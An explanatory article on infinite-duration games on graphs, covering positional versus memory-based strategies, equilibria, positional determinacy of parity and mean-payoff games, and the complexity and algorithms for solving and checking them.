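# Positional and extended-memory strategies in infinite-duration games, and how memory affects the complexity of checking equilibria

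## What are infinite-duration games, strategies, memory and equilibria?

An infinite-duration game is a mathematical model of an interaction that never ends. The players move one shared token along the edges of a finite directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who picks an outgoing edge for the token whenever it arrives there. Play continues forever, producing an infinite path that each player judges. These games are a standard model in automata theory, logic, and program verification and synthesis (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre et al., *Games on Graphs*, 2023).

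Infinite-duration games model systems that have no natural last step, even though no real system runs forever. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam. The dam's controller owns the vertices at which the dam can release water or hold it back, and an opponent representing the weather and the power grid owns the rest. If the controller has to meet every request for power, there is no last request after which the play could be scored.

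The dam and its environment play a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side wins exactly when the other loses. When several firms with their own interests run plants on the same grid, we want to know both who can win and which combinations of strategies are stable, meaning that no firm gains by changing its strategy alone. These stable combinations are called equilibria.

### Arena, play, history, strategy

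An arena consists of a finite set $V$ of vertices, a set $E$ of directed edges, and a division of $V$ into sets $V_i$, where player $i$ owns the vertices in $V_i$. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so any finite path can be extended. A play is an infinite path through the arena, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. Players move one at a time, and all of them see the whole history.

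A graph with three vertices, $a$, $b$ and $c$, can illustrate most of what follows. Player 1 owns $a$ and $c$, Player 2 owns $b$, and the token starts at $a$. From $a$, Player 1 can stay or move to $b$. From $b$, Player 2 can stay or move to $c$. The only edge from $c$ leads back to $c$. The token can never return to a vertex it has left, so it eventually stays at one vertex forever. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) uses this graph with a scoring in which both players get 1 if that vertex is $b$ and 0 otherwise.

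A strategy for player $i$ is a function that takes any history ending in a vertex of $V_i$ and returns the next vertex. It must cover even the histories that the player does not expect. For example, Player 2's strategy prescribes a move after $ab$, after $aab$, after $aaab$ and so on, even if Player 1 never leaves $a$. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, and its outcome is the only play from the starting vertex that agrees with all of them.

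### Positional strategies and memory machines

Because there are infinitely many histories, a strategy is in general an infinite object that nobody can write down in full or give to an algorithm. This is why simple strategies matter in practice.

The simplest strategies are positional, meaning that the next move depends only on the current vertex. A positional strategy can be described by listing one outgoing edge for each vertex the player owns. In the example, Player 2 has exactly two positional strategies, "always stay at $b$" and "always go to $c$". "Memoryless" is a synonym for "positional". Brice's thesis also uses "stationary" for this, but many authors keep "stationary" for strategies that may also choose moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current vertex.

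To use some information about the past, a player can run a memory machine alongside the game. In automata theory this is a Mealy machine, a finite automaton with output. Bruyère and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, write it as a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (M, m_0, \alpha_U, \alpha_N)$$

with a finite set $M$ of memory states, an initial state $m_0$, an update function $\alpha_U : M \times V \to M$ and a next-move function $\alpha_N : M \times V_i \to V$. The machine starts in $m_0$ and reads the vertices of the history one by one, changing state according to $\alpha_U$. When the token reaches a vertex $v$ of player $i$ and the machine is in state $m$, the player moves to $\alpha_N(m, v)$, and only then does the machine read $v$. A strategy that some such machine produces is a finite-memory strategy, and a positional strategy is one for which a single state is enough.

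Suppose Player 2 wants to stay at $b$ for one extra turn and then leave. No positional strategy does this, since it takes two different moves from the same vertex. A machine with two states does. Call them "new" and "seen", and start in "new". Reading $b$ switches the machine to "seen", and reading anything else changes nothing. The next-move function sends Player 2 from $b$ to $b$ in state "new" and from $b$ to $c$ in state "seen". Here it is next to the positional strategy "always stay":

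| History so far | Positional strategy moves to | State of the machine | Machine moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | $b$ | new | $b$ |
| $aab$ | $b$ | new | $b$ |
| $abb$ | $b$ | seen | $c$ |
| $aabb$ | $b$ | seen | $c$ |

Some strategies need more memory than any such machine has. For example, Player 2 could stay at $b$ for exactly as many extra turns as the token spent at $a$, and then leave. If a machine with $k$ states played this strategy, then among the inputs of one to $k+1$ $a$'s, two would leave it in the same state. It would then make the same moves after both, so Player 2 would stay at $b$ equally long after two different waits, which contradicts the rule. The strategy therefore needs infinite memory. "Extended memory" refers to all memory beyond positional play, whether finite or infinite.

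In the three-vertex game, no player gains from the extra memory. Bertrand and colleagues give a smaller game that the player needs memory to win. It has one vertex with two loops, and the player wins by taking both loops infinitely often. A positional strategy takes the same loop forever and loses, but a strategy with two memory states can alternate between the loops and win. For some other objectives, any player who can win can do so with a positional strategy.

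Finite memory can also be built into the arena. The new arena has a vertex $(v, m)$ for each original vertex $v$ and memory state $m$, and its edges also update the memory state. A strategy that used the machine in the old arena becomes a positional strategy in the new one. The new arena is larger, with $|V| \cdot |M|$ vertices. The example has six such vertices, and the token can reach four of them.

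If every player uses a memory machine, the outcome is a lasso, a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. There are only finitely many combinations of a vertex with a state for each machine, so some combination must recur, and the play repeats from then on. The number of combinations can still be large, since thirty players with two-state machines have more than a billion joint memory states.

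### Objectives

An objective fixes which plays a player wins. These are the usual ones:

| Objective | What the player needs |
|---|---|
| Reachability | The token visits a target set at least once. |
| Safety | The token never visits a forbidden set. |
| Büchi | The token visits a target set infinitely often. |
| Co-Büchi | The token visits a forbidden set only finitely often. |
| Parity | Each vertex carries a number, its priority, and the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. |
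| Rabin | Given pairs of sets $(E_j, F_j)$, for at least one pair the token visits $F_j$ infinitely often and $E_j$ only finitely often. |
| Streett | Given such pairs, for every pair, if the token visits $F_j$ infinitely often, it also visits $E_j$ infinitely often. |
| Muller | The set of vertices that the token visits infinitely often belongs to a given list of sets. |
| Mean payoff | Each edge carries a reward, and the player wants the long-run average reward to be as high as possible. |

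Brice illustrates parity objectives with a delivery robot that must keep delivering forever if parcels keep arriving forever. Quiet moments have priority 0, arrivals priority 1 and deliveries priority 2. If deliveries go on forever, the largest recurring priority is 2 and the robot wins. If arrivals go on forever but deliveries stop, it is 1 and the robot loses. If both stop, it is 0 and the robot wins. A second customer whose parcels take precedence adds priorities 3 and 4. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with only two priorities. Some authors, including Brice, use the smallest recurring priority instead of the largest, which changes only the numbering.

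Mean payoff differs from the rest of the table in that the result is a number. With rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ along the play, the payoff is usually

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k .$$

The definition uses the lower limit because the running average may keep oscillating. A play that eventually repeats the rewards 3, 0, 0 forever has payoff 1, whatever rewards came before. We can treat a win-or-lose objective as a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a payoff function $\mu_i$ for each player $i$ covers both cases.

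A strategy is winning if the player who follows it wins whatever the other players do. In two-player zero-sum games with any objective from the table, one of the two players always has a winning strategy (mean payoff needs a threshold that defines a win). This follows from a theorem that Donald Martin proved in 1975. In games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, there may be no winning strategy for either player.

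With more players, or with objectives that are not opposed, there is still a zero-sum game in the background. Pick one player $i$ and let all the others join forces against $i$. The most that $i$ can guarantee from a vertex $v$ in this situation is the coalition value of $v$ for $i$:

$$\mathrm{val}_i(v) = \sup_{\sigma_i} \inf_{\sigma_{-i}} \mu_i(\text{the outcome of } \sigma_i \text{ and } \sigma_{-i} \text{ from } v),$$

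where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. In the three-vertex game, Player 1's coalition value at $a$ is 0, because Player 2 can always spoil things by going to $c$. Player 2's coalition value at $b$ is 1, because staying there is entirely up to Player 2.

### Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no single player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, a profile $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$,

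$$\mu_i(\text{outcome of } \tau_i \text{ and } \sigma_{-i}) \le \mu_i(\text{outcome of } \sigma).$$

An alternative that breaks the inequality is a profitable deviation.

In one Nash equilibrium of the three-vertex game, Player 1 goes to $b$, Player 2 stays there, and both get 1. In another, both get 0. Player 1 stays at $a$ forever, and Player 2 uses the two-state machine from above, so that any visit to $b$ ends in $c$ one turn later. Player 1 cannot do better by going to $b$, because the token would end up in $c$. Player 2 cannot do better either, because the token never reaches a vertex that Player 2 controls.

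However, this equilibrium relies on a threat that Player 2 would have no reason to carry out. If the token reached $b$, Player 2 would get 1 by staying and 0 by carrying out the threat. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the profile never produces. In the example, this means Player 2 has to stay at $b$ once the token is there. Player 1 can then get 1 by going to $b$, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game gives both players 1.

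The threat in the bad equilibrium works equally well with the positional strategy "always go to $c$". In larger games, an equilibrium may require a player to move differently from the same vertex depending on who left the agreed path, which needs memory.

### Three decision problems

The phrase "checking equilibria" covers at least three different problems.

Profile checking is the problem of deciding whether a given strategy profile, encoded as memory machines, is an equilibrium in a given game. The input can contain a separate machine for each player, as in Bruyère and Raskin, or one joint machine for the whole profile, as in Brice and colleagues. With many players, the joint machine can be exponentially larger than the separate ones, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the joint machine may take time exponential in the size of the separate ones.

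In outcome checking, the input is a game and a lasso, with no strategies, and the task is to decide whether some equilibrium has this lasso as its outcome.

The constrained existence problem drops the lasso as well, so the input is only a game with bounds on the payoffs. The task is to decide whether some equilibrium meets the bounds. Brice gives each player a lower and an upper bound. Bruyère and Raskin instead give each player a reference lasso, and the player must prefer the equilibrium's outcome to it.

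The answers to these problems can differ even in a game with three vertices. Suppose Player 1 stays at $a$ and Player 2's strategy is to always stay at $b$. This profile is not a Nash equilibrium, because Player 1 gains by going to $b$. Yet its outcome, $a$ repeated forever, passes the outcome check, because the bad equilibrium above produces the same play. The play that goes from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and stays there also pays 0 to both players, but it fails the outcome check, because Player 2 would rather stay at $b$. If the bounds require Player 1 to get exactly 0, the answer to constrained existence is yes for Nash equilibria and no for subgame-perfect ones.

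Deciding whether an equilibrium exists, without any bounds, is trivial for the win-or-lose objectives in the table, because even a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists for them. Brice credits the proof to Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels. With other preferences, an equilibrium may not exist. Bruyère and Raskin describe a game with one player and two vertices, in which the player wants to reach the second vertex as late as possible but likes never reaching it least of all. The game has no equilibrium, because the player can improve any plan that reaches the second vertex by waiting one more turn, and any plan that never reaches it by going there.

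In profile checking, memory is part of the input, so larger machines make the input longer. In outcome checking and constrained existence, memory is not part of the input, and an algorithm has to account for equilibria of any memory size, including infinite memory.

### Certificates and complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies decision problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input. P is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length.

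A certificate is a short piece of evidence for an answer that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, and in coNP if every no answer has one. For example, it may be hard to find a cycle that passes through every vertex of a graph exactly once, but if someone supplies the order of the vertices, checking it takes one pass through the list. Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium fits coNP more naturally, since a single profitable deviation is enough for a no answer, provided that every profile that is not an equilibrium has a profitable deviation with a short description.

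Bruyère and Raskin prove that outcome checking is in both NP and coNP for a broad class of games, in which a finite automaton reads two plays side by side and determines which one a player prefers. Yes and no answers therefore both have short certificates, and the three-vertex game shows the kind they use. The strategy with which Player 2 punishes a departure, "always go to $c$", certifies that "$a$ forever" is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. The vertex $b$, together with Player 2's better strategy from there, "always stay", certifies that the play ending in $c$ is not. Both strategies are positional, so their descriptions are short.

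A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The cycle problem above is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs from November 2026 that VP and VNP, algebraic analogues of P and NP, are different, but still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture. NP-completeness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

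PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of working space, however long it takes. This space is the algorithm's memory, not the players'. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP, because an algorithm can try all possible certificates one after another, reusing the same space each time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class under the same kind of reduction, and most researchers expect that they have no short certificates.

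A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. The classic example is whether a given program ever stops. Here too a yes answer has finite evidence, the complete record of a run that stops, but no algorithm can compute a limit on how long that record may be for every program. With such a limit, an algorithm could search all records up to that length and answer no if it found none.

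This is also why the size of a player's memory can matter for complexity. The natural certificate for constrained existence is an equilibrium written out as memory machines. If small machines are always enough and profile checking is easy, the problem is in NP. If some games need machines with exponentially many states, the profile is too long to serve as a certificate, and a proof of membership in NP needs a different one. If no computable bound on the number of states exists, a search through all possible profiles may never end.

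## When is a positional strategy enough, and what does that imply for complexity?

In a two-player zero-sum game with a parity or mean-payoff objective, each player has a positional strategy, which uses no memory, that is optimal from every starting vertex, even against an opponent who remembers the whole history. This property is called positional determinacy. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved it for mean-payoff games in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games* (1979). Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla proved it for parity games in 1991, as did Andrzej Mostowski, independently, that same year.

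Call the players Max and Min. Max wants the long-run average reward to be high, and Min wants it to be low. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, state the theorem for mean payoff in roughly this form: every vertex $v$ has a value $\mathrm{val}(v)$, and there are positional strategies $\sigma^*$ for Max and $\tau^*$ for Min such that

$$\inf_{\tau} \mu(\sigma^*, \tau, v) \;=\; \mathrm{val}(v) \;=\; \sup_{\sigma} \mu(\sigma, \tau^*, v) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

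Here $\mu(\sigma,\tau,v)$ is the payoff of the play from $v$ in which Max uses $\sigma$ and Min uses $\tau$. The infimum and supremum run over all strategies, including those with infinite memory, so Max could announce $\sigma^*$ before the game without any disadvantage. Dorfman and Zwick point out that randomising does not help either, because the players move one at a time and the moves involve no chance.

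### An example with two vertices

Max owns $a$ and Min owns $b$. From $a$, Max can stay for a reward of 1 or go to $b$ for a reward of 4. From $b$, Min can go to $a$ for a reward of 0 or stay for a reward of 3. Each player has two positional strategies, and from $a$ the four combinations pay:

| | Min goes from $b$ to $a$ | Min stays at $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Max stays at $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Max goes from $a$ to $b$ | 2 | 3 |

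Judging by the table, the value is 2, but the table covers only positional strategies, and Min might do better with a non-positional one. To rule this out, suppose Max always plays $a \to b$, so the edge $a \to a$ is never used. The two remaining cycles are the one from $a$ to $b$ and back, with mean $(4+0)/2 = 2$, and the loop at $b$, with mean 3. However Min plays, every finite stretch of play consists of these cycles plus at most one leftover edge, so the long-run average cannot fall below 2.

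If we instead fix Min's choice of $b \to a$, the remaining cycles are the loop at $a$, with mean 1, and the round trip, with mean 2, so Max cannot get more than 2. The value is therefore 2 from both vertices.

### A proof for mean payoff

The example works because long paths are mostly cycles. If we follow a path through an arena with $n$ vertices and remove each cycle as soon as it closes, the remaining path never has more than $n-1$ edges. The average reward over a long path is therefore close to a weighted average of the cycles' mean rewards.

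Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski used this to compare the infinite game with a finite one. In the finite game, play stops when the token revisits a vertex, and the payoff is the mean of the cycle this closes. Play lasts at most $n$ moves, so we can solve the game by working backwards. In the example, Max starts at $a$ and either closes the loop for a payoff of 1 or moves to $b$, where Min chooses between a cycle of mean 2 and one of mean 3. Max moves to $b$, Min picks the cycle of mean 2, and the finite game also has value 2.

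If Max has a strategy that guarantees $c$ in the finite game, Max can also guarantee $c$ in the infinite one by following that strategy as if each completed cycle had never happened. Every cycle that closes then has a mean of at least $c$, and the moves outside these cycles are too few to affect the mean in the limit. The same argument works for Min, so the two games have the same value.

This does not yet give positional strategies, because the player has to remember the path since the last cut. In *Games Where You Can Play Optimally Without Any Memory* (2005), Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka found a technique that removes this memory and applies well beyond mean payoff. The argument for mean payoff, given below, also shows that the value exists, so it does not depend on the finite game.

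The proof is by induction on the number of edges minus the number of vertices. If this number is zero, no player has a choice, so there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, suppose Max has at least two edges to choose from at some vertex $v$, and split those edges into two non-empty groups. Let $G_1$ be the game in which Max may use only the first group at $v$, and $G_2$ the game in which Max may use only the second.

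Both games have fewer spare edges than $G$, so by induction they have values $\mathrm{val}_1$ and $\mathrm{val}_2$ and optimal positional strategies $\sigma_1, \tau_1$ and $\sigma_2, \tau_2$, respectively. We number the groups so that $\mathrm{val}_1(v) \ge \mathrm{val}_2(v)$, and write $c$ for $\mathrm{val}_1(v)$. We claim that $\sigma_1$ is also optimal for Max in $G$.

Max can certainly guarantee $\mathrm{val}_1$ in $G$ by playing $\sigma_1$, because Min has exactly the same options in both games. It remains to show that Min can hold Max to $\mathrm{val}_1(u)$ from any starting vertex $u$. Min starts with $\tau_1$. Each time Max leaves $v$ by an edge from the first group, Min plays $\tau_1$ until the next visit to $v$, and each time Max leaves by an edge from the second group, Min plays $\tau_2$. There are three cases:

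- The token never reaches $v$. Then the whole play belongs to $G_1$, where $\tau_1$ holds Max to $\mathrm{val}_1(u)$.
- The token visits $v$ for the last time at some point. From then on the play stays in $G_1$ against $\tau_1$ or in $G_2$ against $\tau_2$, so the payoff is at most $c$. The rewards before that point do not affect a long-run average.
- The token visits $v$ infinitely often. Consider one stretch between two visits, say in $G_1$ against $\tau_1$. It splits into cycles, and each of them has mean at most $c$, since otherwise Max could go to that cycle, repeat it forever and beat an optimal strategy. The same goes for stretches in $G_2$. So no stretch averages more than $c$, and neither does the play.

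In the last two cases we also need $c \le \mathrm{val}_1(u)$. The play reached $v$ from $u$ against $\tau_1$, and from $v$ Max could have obtained $c$ in $G_1$ by switching to $\sigma_1$. Since $\tau_1$ limits Max to at most $\mathrm{val}_1(u)$ in $G_1$, the inequality holds.

So the value exists in $G$, and Max has an optimal positional strategy. If Min has a choice somewhere, the same argument with the roles exchanged gives Min an optimal positional strategy too. If Min has no choice anywhere, Min's only strategy is positional.

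In the proof, Min uses one bit of memory to record which group of edges Max used last. Min can do just as well without that bit, because the symmetric argument gives Min a positional strategy. In the example, splitting Max's edges at $a$ gives one game with value 2 at $a$ and another with value 1, so Max keeps $a \to b$.

### Parity games as mean-payoff games

The result for parity games on finite arenas follows from the mean-payoff result by a translation that Marcin Jurdziński used in 1998. In an arena with $n$ vertices, the translation gives every edge leaving a vertex of priority $p$ the reward $(-n)^p$. For the delivery robot of the previous section, with three vertices, the rewards are 1 for quiet moments, $-3$ for arrivals and 9 for deliveries.

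Take a cycle that repeats no vertex, and let $p$ be its largest priority. If $p$ is even and positive, the sum of the rewards is at least $n^p - (n-1)n^{p-1} = n^{p-1} > 0$. If $p$ is odd, the same calculation shows that the sum is at most $-n^{p-1}$. If $p$ is 0, every reward on the cycle is 1. The cycle therefore has a positive mean exactly when its largest priority is even.

Every value of this mean-payoff game is the mean of some cycle, so it is never 0. From a vertex with positive value, Max's optimal positional strategy allows only positive cycles. The largest priority on each of these cycles is even, so the same strategy wins the parity game. From a vertex with negative value, Min's optimal strategy wins the parity game for the opponent. The rewards can be huge, but $n^p$ has only about $p \log n$ digits, so the translation runs in polynomial time.

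### Which other objectives allow positional play

The induction used little that is specific to averages, and Gimbert and Zielonka identified exactly which properties the proof requires. In their setting, every edge has a colour, such as a reward or a priority, and a player has a preference over infinite sequences of colours. The preference must be what they call monotone and selective.

To state them, let $M$, $N$ and $K$ be sets of finite colour sequences recognisable by finite automata. Let $[M]$ be the set of infinite sequences whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of members of $M$. Write $A \sqsubseteq B$ if every sequence in $A$ is matched or bettered by one in $B$, and $A \sqsubset B$ if some sequence in $B$ is better than every sequence in $A$.

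A preference is monotone if changing the past never reverses a choice between two futures. Formally, if $[xM] \sqsubset [xN]$ for some finite past $x$, then $[yM] \sqsubseteq [yN]$ for every finite past $y$. The preference of a player who wants either red first and then green forever, or blue first and then yellow forever, is not monotone. Suppose a red edge and a blue edge lead to the same vertex, where the player can choose green forever or yellow forever. The player should choose green after red and yellow after blue, so no positional strategy is optimal from the starting points of both edges.

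A preference is selective if mixing two behaviours never beats sticking to the best option:

$$[(M \cup N)^* K] \;\sqsubseteq\; [M^*] \cup [N^*] \cup [K].$$

The left side contains the plays in which the player can switch between $M$ and $N$ any number of times and may then move on to $K$. The right side contains the plays in which the player commits to one of the three. The game with two loops from the previous section, where the player must take both loops infinitely often, violates this condition because alternating between the loops wins, while repeating only one of them loses. Mean payoff satisfies the condition because an average of averages is never higher than the highest of them.

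Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both players have optimal positional strategies in all finite arenas if and only if the preference and its reverse are both monotone and selective. A corollary, often easier to use than these conditions, reduces the question to one-player games. If Max has an optimal positional strategy in every finite arena where Max controls every vertex, and Min has one in every finite arena where Min controls every vertex, then both players have optimal positional strategies in all finite two-player arenas. The one-player case is easy for mean payoff, since the player can go to the best reachable cycle and repeat it forever.

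The theorem covers only preferences for which neither player needs memory. Some objectives are positional for only one player. For instance, if a player with a Rabin objective can win, they can do so with a positional strategy, but their opponent may need memory.

*Positional ω-regular languages* (Antonio Casares and Pierre Ohlmann, 2024) settled the one-sided question for all $\omega$-regular objectives. An objective is $\omega$-regular if a finite automaton reading the play can recognise it, as is true of every win-or-lose objective in the previous section's table. Casares and Ohlmann call an objective positional if, in every arena, finite or infinite, the player pursuing it can win with a positional strategy whenever that player can win at all.

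Their criterion uses deterministic parity automata, which read the colours of the play, output a priority at each step, and accept if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. An objective is positional exactly when some such automaton recognises it and can be given extra silent transitions, which read no colour, without accepting any new sequence. For every two states $q$ and $q'$ and every even priority $x$, the added transitions must include either one of priority $x$ from $q$ to $q'$ or one of priority $x+1$ from $q'$ to $q$.

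The two-loop game shows what goes wrong otherwise. Call the loops red and blue. The natural automaton has a state $R$ that waits for red and a state $B$ that waits for blue. In each state, it outputs priority 0 and switches to the other state when the awaited colour arrives, and outputs priority 1 and stays when the other colour arrives.

For $x = 0$, the criterion requires a silent transition of priority 0 from $R$ to $B$ or one of priority 1 from $B$ to $R$. With the first, the automaton can read blue in state $B$, move to $R$ and return silently to $B$, so it accepts "blue forever", which is a losing play. With the second, it accepts "red forever" in the same way. Since the objective is not positional, no other automaton for it meets the criterion either.

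Roughly speaking, the silent transitions rank the states from better to worse. Two histories that end at the same vertex may leave the automaton in different states, but if the states are ranked, the player can use the move that wins from the worse state in both cases. In the two-loop game neither state is worse, because the player has just taken a different loop in each and still needs the other one.

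One consequence that Casares and Ohlmann derive is a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether an objective is positional, given a deterministic parity automaton for it. Another is that it is again enough to check finite one-player games. They also prove that the union of two positional $\omega$-regular objectives is positional if neither depends on any finite beginning of the play. Eryk Kopczyński had conjectured this, and it gives a quick proof that Rabin objectives are positional, since they are unions of objectives with a single pair.

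### Short certificates for both answers

Because mean-payoff games are positionally determined, deciding whether $\mathrm{val}(v) \ge t$, for a vertex $v$ and a number $t$, is in both NP and coNP.

If the answer is yes, the certificate is an optimal positional strategy for Max, which consists of one edge for each of Max's vertices. The verifier deletes Max's other edges, leaving a graph in which only Min has choices. Min's best option there is to reach the cycle with the smallest mean, so the verifier accepts if every cycle reachable from $v$ has a mean of at least $t$. If the answer is no, the certificate is an optimal positional strategy for Min. The verifier deletes Min's other edges and checks that every cycle reachable from $v$ has a mean below $t$.

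The remaining step is to find the smallest cycle mean in polynomial time, and Richard Karp gave a formula for it in 1978. Pick a start vertex from which the token can reach every other vertex, and let $D_k(u)$ be the smallest total reward of a path with exactly $k$ edges from there to $u$, or infinity if there is no such path. The smallest cycle mean is

$$\min_u \max_{0 \le k < n} \frac{D_n(u) - D_k(u)}{n-k},$$

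where $u$ runs over the vertices with finite $D_n(u)$.

In the example, when Max always plays $a \to b$ and the start vertex is $a$, we have $D_0(a) = 0$, $D_1(b) = 4$, $D_2(a) = 4$ and $D_2(b) = 7$. Vertex $a$ contributes $(4-0)/2 = 2$ and $b$ contributes $(7-4)/1 = 3$. The minimum is 2, so the strategy $a \to b$ certifies that the value is at least 2.

This argument requires a positional witness for every yes answer and every no answer, and the one-player game that remains after fixing a strategy must be solvable in polynomial time. Parity games meet both requirements, since after fixing a strategy it is enough to check whether any reachable cycle has a largest priority of the wrong parity. When positional strategies suffice for only one player, as with Rabin objectives, the argument gives membership in only one of NP and coNP.

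A problem in both NP and coNP cannot be NP-complete unless the two classes are equal, which most researchers doubt. Jurdziński showed in 1998 that mean-payoff games belong to the smaller classes UP and coUP, which also require each certificate to be unique. For decades there were good reasons to expect a polynomial algorithm, but nobody could find one. In October 2026, Dorfman and Zwick still described mean-payoff games as "one of the simplest combinatorial problems with such a status".

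Given an optimal strategy for Max, we can compute all the values in polynomial time by solving the one-player game that remains. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding an optimal strategy for Min is still as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to a polynomial number of calls, even when we have Max's strategy and the values. The same holds for finding both players' optimal strategies when only the values are known.

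To see why, change the rewards in the example so that the edge $b \to a$ has reward 2 and all other edges have reward 0. The value is 0 everywhere, because Min can stay at $b$. Staying at $a$ is optimal for Max. Against that strategy, Min loses nothing by going from $b$ to $a$, because the token then stays at $a$ forever with reward 0. So $b \to a$ is a best response to an optimal strategy, but it is not optimal for Min, because Max can switch to $a \to b$ and collect an average of 1. Dorfman and Zwick note that a pair of positional strategies is optimal if and only if each is a best response to the other from every vertex, and an algorithm can check that in polynomial time.

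### Algorithms for parity games

Positional determinacy reduces solving each of these games to a finite search, but an arena with $n$ vertices and two edges at each has $2^n$ positional pairs. Strategy improvement is a more selective search. It starts with any positional strategy for one player, computes the opponent's best response, switches to edges that look better given the resulting values, and repeats until nothing improves. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) shows that for some games in a special class of mean-payoff games, a run of strategy improvement corresponds to a run of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Strategy improvement often works well in practice, but in 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which its standard versions take exponentially many steps.

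Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan made a big advance on parity games in 2017 with a quasipolynomial algorithm. Its running time is about $n^{O(\log d)}$ for $n$ vertices and $d$ priorities, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Bertrand and colleagues present three families of algorithms with bounds of this type, based on attractor decompositions, separating automata and value iteration.

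The version with separating automata depends directly on positional determinacy. Let Even be the player who wants the largest recurring priority to be even. The algorithm uses a finite automaton that reads the priorities of a play. It must accept every play from an $n$-vertex graph in which the largest priority on every cycle is even, and reject every play that Even loses. It may accept or reject any other play, and this freedom allows it to have only quasipolynomially many states.

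We build the automaton into the arena, as in the previous section, and change Even's goal to keeping the automaton from ever rejecting. This is a safety game, and safety games are easy to solve. If Even can win the parity game, Even can do so with a positional strategy. That strategy allows only even cycles, so the automaton accepts every resulting play and Even also wins the safety game. If Even cannot win the parity game, the opponent has a strategy under which Even loses every play, so the automaton rejects each of them. The automaton therefore only needs to be correct on plays that positional strategies can produce.

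In 2019 Wojciech Czerwiński and colleagues proved that every separating automaton needs at least a quasipolynomial number of states, so algorithms built on these automata cannot run in polynomial time.

### Algorithms for mean-payoff games

The oldest practical method for mean-payoff games is value iteration, which Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson analysed in 1996. It computes the best total that Max can guarantee in a game of $k$ moves, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. In the example, the total from $a$ is the larger of 1 plus the previous total from $a$ and 4 plus the previous total from $b$. The total from $b$ is the smaller of 0 plus the previous total from $a$ and 3 plus the previous total from $b$:

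| Moves $k$ | Total from $a$ | Total from $b$ | Average per move from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 2.2 |

The average approaches 2 slowly. If the rewards are integers of size at most $W$, the total after $k$ moves differs from $k$ times the value by at most $2nW$. Two cycles with different means can differ by as little as about $1/n^2$, so the algorithm needs on the order of $n^3 W$ rounds before it can round to the exact value. This running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning polynomial in the rewards but exponential in their number of digits. For large rewards, the best bounds before 2026 came from randomised algorithms that run in subexponential time. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) was still contributing to that line of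 work in July 2026.

Recent progress came from treating the game as a fixed-point problem. Suppose a reward that arrives one move later counts only $\beta$ times as much, for some discount factor $\beta$ below 1. In the example, the discounted values satisfy

$$v_a = \max(1 + \beta v_a,\; 4 + \beta v_b), \qquad v_b = \min(\beta v_a,\; 3 + \beta v_b).$$

The solution is $v_a = 4/(1-\beta^2)$ and $v_b = 4\beta/(1-\beta^2)$, with the same two strategies as before. Multiplying these values by $1-\beta$ gives $4/(1+\beta)$ and $4\beta/(1+\beta)$, which both tend to 2 as $\beta$ tends to 1.

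The right-hand sides define a map from pairs of numbers to pairs of numbers, and the value is its fixed point, the pair that the map leaves unchanged. The map multiplies the distance between any two pairs by at most $\beta$, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Applying the map repeatedly therefore always converges to the value, but it may take exponentially many steps when $\beta$ is very close to 1. A method that finds such fixed points faster, even when $\beta$ is close to 1, also solves these games faster.

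Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, credit Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first subexponential algorithm for this fixed-point problem and, through it, the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for mean-payoff games. In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina reduced the running time to quasipolynomial in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*.

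The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point, with one dimension per vertex of the game. In each round, for every dimension, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the side length. The hard part is deciding which face can move without excluding the fixed point. The algorithm gets weak hints about this by solving two problems of half the dimension, and it combines many of these hints by majority vote.

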